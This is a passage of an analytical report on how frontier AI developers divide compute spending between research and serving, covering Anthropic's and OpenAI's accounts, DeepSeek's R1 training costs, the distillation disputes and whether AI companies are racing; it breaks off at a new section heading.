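Kahn reports that Anthropic's cost of revenue rose 135 percent from a year earlier, which puts it at about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. EconoTimes gives total compute expense of $2.334 billion for that period. Spending on serving therefore grew 2.35-fold in a year, and spending on the rest of compute grew about fivefold. This calculation treats the whole cost of revenue as compute in both years. A change in what Anthropic counts there would distort the comparison, but only a large change would reverse the result.

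Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year is a poor guide to how it divides its spending, because about $72.4 billion of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes and other financial instruments. The operating loss, which excludes those revaluations, was $693 million. The company made its first operating profit in the second quarter (Williams 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*).

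Anthropic's compute spending rose again in the third quarter, to $9.863 billion according to Sacra. That was about 77 percent more than in the second quarter, while revenue rose 47 percent. Part of the increase came from higher prices for computing. Anthropic blamed a fall in its profit margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term capacity that cost more than usual. Sacra doesn't divide the quarter's spending between research and serving. If serving had still cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the first half, it would have come to $2.5 billion, a quarter of the total. The real share was probably higher, because Anthropic had cut its prices and was paying more for some of its chips.

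### OpenAI's accounts

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. About half of the costs, $17 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing and one of its investors. The reported figures do not divide computing between research and customers.

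This roughly fits Epoch AI's estimates that OpenAI spent $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and split its capacity about evenly between R&D and inference, which would put its total compute spending at about $18 billion. The comparison is imprecise because OpenAI also rents from other suppliers, and some of its payments to Microsoft may be for things other than computing.

The estimates suggest that OpenAI's spending was shifting towards serving customers. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year, but its R&D compute grew only 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025. If total spending grew at its usual rate that year, serving must have grown much faster than research. The 2025 R&D figure rests on projections, so this is weaker evidence than Anthropic's accounts, but it points to a real difference between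 the two companies. OpenAI serves a very large number of people through ChatGPT, while Anthropic earned about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from businesses that pay for what they use.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about $9 billion | about 50 percent |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.3 billion | $1.0 billion | 44 percent |
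| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40 percent |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $6.0 to 6.5 billion | $2.4 to 3.0 billion | 27 to 33 percent |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21 percent |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5 percent |

The rows for OpenAI and for Anthropic's full year are outside estimates. Anthropic's half-year rows combine reported totals with the assumption that all compute not used for serving went to research.

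### Inside Anthropic's research budget

Financial accounts group all research together. In September 2026, Anthropic published more detailed measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on developers to coordinate a slowdown. The publication covers how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to research.

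The allocation figures cover only the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D compute and AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent. Anthropic's research spending averaged roughly $250 million a week in the first half of the year, and at that rate the shares would be about $15 million and $30 million. The two shares can't be added together because the categories can overlap, since an AI agent can also do safety research.

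Both are shares of research compute, so they don't show how spending divides between research and customers. A week is also a short sample. A large training run that started or finished in July would change every other percentage, even if the amount of safety work stayed the same. EconoTimes does not specify whether the 12 percent covers only the tokens that agents write or also the experiments they launch, which could use far more compute.

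Still, 12 percent is already more than the share of OpenAI's R&D compute that went to final runs in 2024. The two figures come from different companies and years, but they show roughly how quickly a new use of compute can become as large as the one people used to measure. Anthropic has discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to research agents. It expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down, and plans to let independent evaluators monitor them from inside the company.

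### Two meanings of "inference spending"

"Inference spending" can mean the cost of all the computing that runs finished or partly trained models, or only the cost of serving customers. The first includes inference used for research, such as research agents, RL rollouts and synthetic data, and can be billions of dollars higher.

A hypothetical company spends $10 billion on compute, $4 billion of it on customers and $6 billion on research. If $2 billion of the research money goes to RL and four-fifths of the RL chips generate attempts, as in the set-up that Khatri and colleagues used, then $1.6 billion of it is spent on inference. Research agents use another $0.7 billion, close to the 12 percent that Anthropic measured, and generating synthetic data uses $0.5 billion. With the $4 billion for customers, inference totals $6.8 billion. An analyst could accurately report either that the company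 spends about two-thirds of its compute budget on inference or that it spends most of it on research, because $2.8 billion counts as both.

Some work fits neither category. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run consisted almost entirely of inference, but it served no customer and was not intended to produce a new model. Other spending is counted as research but is meant to reduce the cost of serving customers, as when a developer trains a small model for longer so that it is cheaper to run. A company that did more of this would seem to be shifting money from serving to research.

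Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to separate these categories in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, user, model and kind of data. It would then label the job as R&D, external inference, internal inference or monitoring, and adjust for the different speeds of its chips before publishing the totals. Readers could then distinguish customer use from research use, even if both ran on the same model.

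The labels would still depend on the company's honesty. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would be too weak to verify an agreed slowdown, since a developer would have a strong incentive to disguise research as something else. They think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. In their example, an ordinary company devotes 66 percent of its compute to capabilities research, but that number is illustrative and does not come from a real developer.

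People in the AI industry often claim that inference makes up about two-thirds of AI computing. That figure covers everyone who owns or rents AI chips, including banks, retailers and social networks that run models but seldom train large ones, so it can be misleading about how frontier labs divide their compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

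The industry figure is therefore compatible with developers that spend most of their budgets on research. Suppose the five used 45 percent of the world's compute and devoted 40 percent of it to serving customers. Inference would still make up two-thirds of the total if everyone else used about 88 percent of their compute for it. The industry figure could also rise solely because ordinary businesses adopt AI, without any change in how frontier developers divide their money.

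### Which way the money moved

Anthropic and OpenAI both spent more on serving customers. As a share of compute spending, this probably rose at OpenAI in 2025 and fell at Anthropic over the following year. The accounts therefore don't support the claim that frontier spending as a whole moved from research to serving. The evidence for a shift to inference is stronger if "inference" includes running models for research, because RL and research agents have both grown, but no developer has published enough data to calculate that share.

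Spending figures also understate how much more work Anthropic's models did for customers. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 14-fold while its cost of revenue grew 2.35-fold, so the cost of serving customers fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15. This may partly reflect customers choosing more expensive models and Anthropic making better use of the same chips, but it also fits Epoch AI's argument that the inference needed for a given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. The number of tokens served could easily have grown faster than research compute even as serving's share of spending shrank.

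This qualifies Ord's worry about recurring costs. Anthropic pays again for every answer, but its customers paid it almost seven times what the answers cost to produce. In the first half of 2026, it spent around 40 cents of each dollar of revenue on research compute. Growth in serving therefore helped pay for research, although the two still competed for the same chips when capacity was short. Whether this continues depends on prices. Anthropic has already had to cut them, and it estimates that the cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

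The accounts are least useful for tracking the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because developers report both as research, along with the many experiments that precede each. A developer could move half its research budget from one to the other without changing its published accounts.

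## What open reasoning models showed, and whether they caused the shift

Company accounts don't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning (RL), but the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published chip-hours for each. It released a conventional model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. It built both on the same pretrained base and let anyone download them. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at a tiny stated cost, but most of the evidence suggests that it did not start the industry's shift to RL. The frontier developers had already shifted, and DeepSeek mainly affected the companies trailing them and what the public knew.

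### From V3 to R1

V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND rule takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The full training took 2.79 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with the largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the superior H100 and performed no better. Nearly all of that elevenfold difference comes from the models' design, because Meta trained Llama on about the same amount of text, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, 11 times as many as V3.

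In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two reasoning models they trained from the V3 base. For the first, R1-Zero, they applied GRPO directly to the base model without showing it any worked solutions. At each update the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. It earned rewards for a correct final answer and for writing its reasoning in the required format. Over 10,400 updates, its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew much longer, although it was not rewarded for length, and late in training it began to write "wait" and rework earlier steps.

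These settings put an upper limit on the size of the R1-Zero run. The model made 10,400 × 32 × 16, or 5.3 million, attempts. DeepSeek capped each one at about 33,000 tokens for most of the run and about 66,000 for the rest, so the model generated at most 210 billion tokens. By the 8N rule, that took at most 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2 percent of the compute used to pretrain V3. R1's training used less than half as many chip-hours as R1-Zero's, so Epoch AI's assumption of 2 trillion tokens for R1 was far too high.

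R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and did poorly outside mathematics, science and code. To make R1, Guo and colleagues started again from the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and then ran RL. They collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model and added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation. They then fine-tuned the base model on this collection and finished with a second round of RL that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

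| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
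| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

All scores except the Codeforces ratings are percentages. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, so test conditions may have differed. AIME 2025 is a fairer check because it came out after R1's training. R1 solved 75 percent of it and o1 solved 80 percent.

R1 was close to o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, but well behind in factual recall and code editing. It fixed only slightly more software bugs than V3. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little RL on software engineering because each attempt took so long to test.

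### What the stated costs leave out

DeepSeek put the cost of V3 at $5.576 million, or 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It gave no figure for R1 until September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The supplement lists $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1, a total of $294,000 at the same hourly price. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says this is in addition to the roughly $6 million for the base model. V3 accounts for 95 percent of the combined $5.9 million.

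The V3 figure is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to predict that a model of this kind would need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

But it covers only the final run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. R1's total likewise omits trials on a model with 30 billion parameters, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips, and RL on two smaller models that never improved on AIME. It also omits DeepSeek's abandoned attempts to score each reasoning step separately and to use tree search, which Go programs use to explore many possible moves. Neither total includes salaries.

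The two totals also obscure a circular dependency, because DeepSeek post-trained V3 partly on reasoning generated by an early R1-series model. The V3 report counts 5,000 chip-hours for post-training but leaves out those used to make the model that generated the examples.

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cited an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. If the report is right, V3's final training run used about 0.6 percent of the computing time those chips could supply in a year. Amodei guessed that major US developers had two to three times as many chips and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from theirs. He seems to have understated the gap, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had nearly eight times DeepSeek's reported capacity at the end of 2024.

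Amodei is more convincing on the cost of the final run. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier, cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was behind the US models by another factor of two. A developer keeping pace with the trend could then train a model like V3 for an eighth of what the US models had cost. Eight times V3's stated cost is about $45 million, which is consistent with the figure for Sonnet. Amodei had a motive to play down a competitor, and the factor of two is only a judgement, but people at the time made a worse comparison, between DeepSeek's $6 million for one run and the billions that US companies spent on everything.

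### Whether developers had already turned to RL

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 |
| November 2024 | The Information and Reuters report disappointing results from large pretraining runs; Alibaba releases QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model |
| December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 and previews o3; DeepSeek releases V3 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Amodei publishes his essay |
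| September 2025 | Nature publishes the R1 paper, now with costs |

R1 came too late to have started the shift. Epoch AI dates the new post-training methods to about September 2024, and OpenAI had shown a second generation of reasoning models by December. At least some of the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 must have come before R1. In his essay, Amodei writes that RL on chains of thought became a new focus of scaling in 2024, that Anthropic, DeepSeek and many others had found it to work, and that R1 was essentially a replication of o1. DeepSeek itself had a reasoning model good enough to help train V3 before the end of 2024.

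Developers also had a reason unrelated to DeepSeek to look beyond pretraining. The models covered in the press reports of November 2024 included one that OpenAI called Orion internally and later released as GPT-4.5. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-4.5 would be the company's last model without a chain of thought. DeepSeek had released R1 just over three weeks earlier, and OpenAI is unlikely to have changed its plans that quickly.

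The R1 paper also gave no reason to cut pretraining. RL failed on two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. It began to work well only on models with 32 billion parameters or more, and Guo and colleagues advise others to start from a large, capable base model. Factors other than size also mattered. When they ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Both results fit the later chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, in which better pretraining made RL more productive.

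### Whether R1 sped it up

R1 had a large effect on companies that did not yet know how to train a reasoning model. OpenAI had shown that o1 improved with more RL but had not explained its method. Two popular guesses were step-by-step scoring and tree search. DeepSeek reported that it could not get either to work at scale, but that a much simpler method had succeeded. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for Nature, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which lets others check and improve the algorithms.

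Other developers built on this work within months. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on R1's reasoning, and GRPO became the starting point for work as different as Cursor's coding models and the chess study. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 10.9 million times.

Evidence that R1 made frontier developers spend more on RL is much weaker. A week after its release, Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, but would continue with its research plan, and that compute mattered more than ever. xAI raised RL compute about tenfold between Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released after R1. But OpenAI had made a similar jump between o1 and o3 without DeepSeek's example, so xAI might have done so too. The benchmark trends do not support the claim either, since neither of the speed-ups that nostalgebraist found at OpenAI and Anthropic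 falls in the months after R1.

DeepSeek more plausibly contributed to the shift through price competition. At launch it charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Eleven days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at $4.40. OpenAI had announced in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so R1 cannot explain the release date, though it may have affected the price. Price pressure gives a developer good reason to run more RL on a small model, which is cheap to serve, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Epoch AI attributes that decision to market pressure, but the competitor it gives as an example is Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. DeepSeek probably added to competitive pressure that was already strong.

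### Why January 2025 became the turning point in public

R1 clearly drew a lot of public attention. Investors around the world sold technology shares, fearing that cheaper models would threaten Nvidia and the leading AI companies, according to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent. Amodei called the drop baffling and thought people should have taken notice a month earlier, because V3 contained the real engineering advances. He suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it displayed its chain of thought, whereas o1 showed users only the final answer.

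Investors seem to have reasoned that if good models had become cheap, developers would need fewer chips. Amodei argued that developers would buy more. If a new method halves the cost of a given level of ability, a company with $100 million to spend on training can still spend it all and get a better model. In his account, developers had always used savings this way because a more capable model was worth so much to them.

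This also weakens the idea that R1 caused the shift by proving that RL was cheap. RL was cheap in January 2025 because every developer had done so little of it. Amodei called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could make good reasoning models if they had a strong base model. He expected it to pass quickly as companies raised their RL spending towards hundreds of millions of dollars.

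### What it costs to follow

A company behind the frontier can catch up by repeating the leaders' RL or by distilling a stronger model. DeepSeek compared the two methods on 32-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. After more than 10,000 RL updates, one model scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024. Another scored 72.6 percent after DeepSeek fine-tuned it, without RL, on the 800,000 examples it had used for R1. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent, about three times GPT-4o's score.

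Distillation also took very little compute. The examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek made two or three training passes over them. Three passes with a 32-billion-parameter model take 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which costs less than $6,000 at the utilisation and price in the earlier worked example. But someone has to train the teacher model first. Guo and colleagues expect that moving beyond the best existing models will still take stronger base models and more RL.

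A developer that distills a competitor's model also has to pay for the tokens that model generates. At o1's launch price, 4.3 billion tokens would have cost about $260,000, almost as much as all of R1's training, and OpenAI did not show o1's reasoning. In early 2025, a capable developer therefore saved little besides the cost of experiments by copying a competitor instead of running its own RL. Once a frontier RL run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, copying could save nearly all of that, because distillation need not get more expensive as RL grows.

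A follower could also save by running fewer experiments. Denain and Wu list several ways to do this. The follower can read papers and listen to rumours, study how a leading model behaves, or learn that something is possible and concentrate on that. They looked for signs of this in the share of research compute that MiniMax and Z.ai use for final training runs, and found no clear pattern.

That share is a weak test, though, because a follower that halves its spending on both experiments and final runs will show the same share as before. Total spending is more informative. OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on R&D compute in a year as either company. Following was clearly far cheaper, although part of the difference reflects the followers' weaker models.

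Amodei's prediction that the cheap period would end quickly has only partly held up. Cursor still needed a great deal of RL to turn Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 into a competitive coding agent, and DeepSeek had found RL slow for software engineering. But by July 2026, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, was good enough for US officials to allege that it relied on stolen technology.

### The dispute over distillation

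The US government attributes such models to distillation. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of using it to copy frontier models (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). The agencies' joint statement dates the practice to at least 2024 (Bloomberg, 2026, *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*), names six companies and alleges that the Chinese government knew (China Economic Review, 2026, *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations*). OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of the month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

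China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In July, Beijing had accused US companies of training on Chinese data (AFP, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). The ministry's reply does not really address the accusation against Chinese companies. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, and the dispute is about whether Chinese companies did so on a large scale.

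The evidence varies by model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers saw no proof of IP theft by Kimi K3, and some credited its technical innovations. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because a model can pick up the habit from AI-written text on the web. The evidence is stronger for MiniMax, which by Anthropic's count collected more exchanges with Claude than DeepSeek or Moonshot did.

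R1 is a poor example of distillation from OpenAI. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers by OpenAI's models, which may have helped the base model, but denies adding such text on purpose. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have copied it directly. R1-Zero learned from its own attempts and a program that checked them. RL also greatly improved Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so that model's training data could not have included o1's answers. The statements and experiments are DeepSeek's own, but they fit what other developers have since found when applying RL to open base models.

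Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. Widespread use does not show how much distillation contributed to any later model's ability, but Reuters notes that the practice could weaken US curbs on chip sales to China.

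Distillation may matter more from now on because Chinese developers are short of chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Frontier RL requires a very large number of chips, but training on a few billion tokens of another model's reasoning requires few.

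## Does a flat pretraining run mean less racing?

A developer is racing if the threat of a rival getting ahead makes it spend more, move faster or take fewer precautions than it otherwise would. Outsiders can estimate what a developer does, but they can't observe what it would do without that threat. Two people can therefore agree on the size of every training run and still disagree about whether the companies are racing.

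### What would count as racing

A company is racing when fear of falling behind its competitors affects how much it spends on development, how soon it releases a model or how carefully it tests one. It can race in one of these ways without the others. For example, it might raise its research budget to match a rival's and still finish every safety test. Growth in spending does not by itself show racing, because a company with no competitors would also buy more chips if its models became more useful or more people wanted to pay for them. Ordinary competition is closer to racing but is not the same. When Anthropic cuts its prices, it competes for customers, but the cut does not in itself change how the company builds models.

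Four signs would suggest racing, though each can also have another cause.

| Sign | How racing would produce it | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Total R&D compute rises | Developers spend more to keep up | Research pays better, or revenue makes it affordable |
| Releases come faster | Developers hurry to match one another | Better methods, or smaller updates |
| Safety testing gets shorter | Developers accept less testing to release sooner | Automated tests take less time |
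| Managers explain decisions by rivals' moves | The rival changed what they did | The rival is a convenient excuse |

The last sign is the easiest to fake, but it bears most directly on the definition, because a manager who moved a date because of a competitor knows what the date would otherwise have been.

### The argument that racing eased

The case for less racing has two premises and a conclusion.

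1. The size of a developer's pretraining run shows how hard it is racing.
2. Pretraining runs stopped growing.
3. Therefore developers were racing less.

The second premise is true of OpenAI's flagship models up to GPT-5, but not of the largest runs, which kept growing, though more slowly. So the argument applies at most to one company for about two and a half years.

The first premise was more plausible when each new generation of models came from a far larger run. But final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and that share of the compute can stay level however much the rest changes.

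A worse problem is that rivalry may have helped keep GPT-5 small. If Epoch AI is right that OpenAI chose a smaller model partly because Anthropic was ahead in coding and time was short, the flat run was partly a result of racing. Even if that explanation is wrong, when reinforcement learning (RL) improves models more than pretraining does for the same spending, developers have reason to hold pretraining steady whether or not they are racing, so the flat run isn't evidence of less racing.

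Sometimes a missing run reflects restraint. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to protect its parameters against theft. Anthropic disclosed the delay in a prospectus, where it also warns investors that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors. This is modest evidence against the idea that the company always puts speed first, since a month is short and protecting a model from theft also protects its developer's lead. On a chart of run sizes, the delay would look the same as a decision to spend the money on RL.

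### A flat run inside a growing budget

A hypothetical developer spends $2 billion on R&D compute one year and $6 billion the next, but spends the same amount pretraining its flagship model each year.

| Use of R&D compute | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the flagship | $200 million | $200 million |
| RL on the flagship | $20 million | $600 million |
| Experiments and unreleased models | $1,500 million | $3,700 million |
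| Synthetic data | $180 million | $700 million |
| Research agents | $100 million | $800 million |
| Total | $2,000 million | $6,000 million |

If the price of computing hasn't changed, the two pretraining runs are the same size. Pretraining has fallen from 10 to 3.3 percent of the budget, while spending on everything else has grown 3.2-fold. Anyone who judged the company's effort by its pretraining run would miss the extra $4 billion.

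The table still doesn't show whether the company is racing. If it would have spent $1 billion in the first year and $3 billion in the second without rivals, then rivalry added $1 billion and later $3 billion, so racing tripled along with the budget. But if RL became so profitable that the company would have spent $5.5 billion in the second year anyway, then rivalry added only $0.5 billion that year, and racing fell by half while the budget tripled. Both cases fit every number in the table, and telling them apart would require knowing how the managers set the budget.

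### The argument that the race moved

The opposing argument starts from the rest of the budget.

1. Developers' total effort kept rising.
2. Developers raise their effort in response to rivals.
3. RL, computation at the time of use and serving now do the job that ever larger pretraining runs used to do.
4. Therefore the race moved from pretraining to these other uses.

There is strong evidence that total effort has risen. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, and estimated 1.9 for the end of 2025. Power capacity roughly tripled each year. Computing capacity grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more work per watt.

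Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's gigawatts into H100-equivalents by assuming that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia had recently been selling, then dividing the power by what each chip draws in its server. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, is 1.64 million. The methods agree less well for 2024, when the first gives 384,000 and the second 506,000. OpenAI's capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 by the first method and 3.2-fold by the second.

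Anthropic had about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 (range 145,000 to 298,000) and between 1.1 and 1.3 million a year later. The later estimate rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Together, the estimates imply that capacity grew more than fivefold in a year when Anthropic's reported cloud spending grew only 2.7-fold. Epoch AI suggests that much of the capacity may have arrived late in the year, or that Anthropic pays less for Amazon's and Google's chips. The fivefold figure also needs caution because the memo is a competitor's estimate, but even 2.7-fold growth in spending would be hard to describe as a lull.

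Companies use computing capacity to serve models as well as for research, but research compute grew too. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's R&D compute nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's accounts imply that its research compute grew about fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

Developers have also committed to much more compute. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

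Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments reached $900.9 billion in November, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due before the end of 2030. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total is conditional or can be terminated, so nearly a quarter may never come due. The payments due soonest are a better guide to current plans. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, about 1.8 times what it would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate. The comparison is rough because payments and accounting expenses fall on different dates.

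Anthropic seems to have bought computing capacity cautiously by its own standards, even though these sums look like a race. Amodei explained at a conference in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows its revenue. If it buys too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He described planning around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes. A company determined to outbuild its rivals at any risk would plan for more growth. Anthropic's caution apparently proved expensive later. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges it once underestimated its needs. In the third quarter of 2026, it rented $5 billion of computing on costly short-term contracts.

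### Whether serving capacity is also research capacity

A developer that buys chips for customers may be able to use them for research later. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that training and serving can run on the same processors, and that Anthropic has built software that assigns its work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several cloud providers. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, describes similar flexibility in a passage of its prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). The company says it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data center while renting part of its capacity to Anthropic.

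RL makes it easier than pretraining did to switch chips between serving and training, because generating rollouts is inference, which serving chips already do. A developer could serve customers during the day and generate rollouts at night on the same machines.

Even a small transfer would be large by the standards of a training run. OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference at the end of 2025, if it divided its capacity evenly. A tenth of those, running 16-bit arithmetic at 30 percent of peak speed for 90 days, would perform

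87,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.3 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is about the estimated size of GPT-4.5's whole training run.

OpenAI couldn't simply use its serving chips for a pretraining run, because such a run needs many chips with fast connections between them, and a company may spread its serving chips over many sites. Chips of different makes also need different software.

Contracts restrict transfers too. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on computing equal to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI may be unable to reassign those machines, which is one reason Epoch AI leaves them out of its OpenAI total. Epoch does count the machines on which cloud companies serve Claude, because Anthropic pays for them. It puts them at roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute, but Anthropic may be unable to move them to research. Labs can also lose access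 to rented chips. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, which makes them a risky basis for a training run of several months. Anthropic warns that its cloud suppliers, which develop AI themselves, could put their own needs first.

Lost income is often the largest obstacle to moving capacity from customers to research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost seven dollars for each dollar it spent on serving. At that average, moving $100 million of capacity would have cost nearly $700 million in revenue. The loss could be much smaller if Anthropic started with free users or idle hours.

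A developer can therefore use capacity it bought for customers to do more research, at the expense of sales. That makes the capacity relevant to racing, but counting all of it would exaggerate how much racing there is. If demand disappoints, a developer still has to pay for its chips, so it has a strong incentive to use them for research.

### Whether the effort responds to rivals

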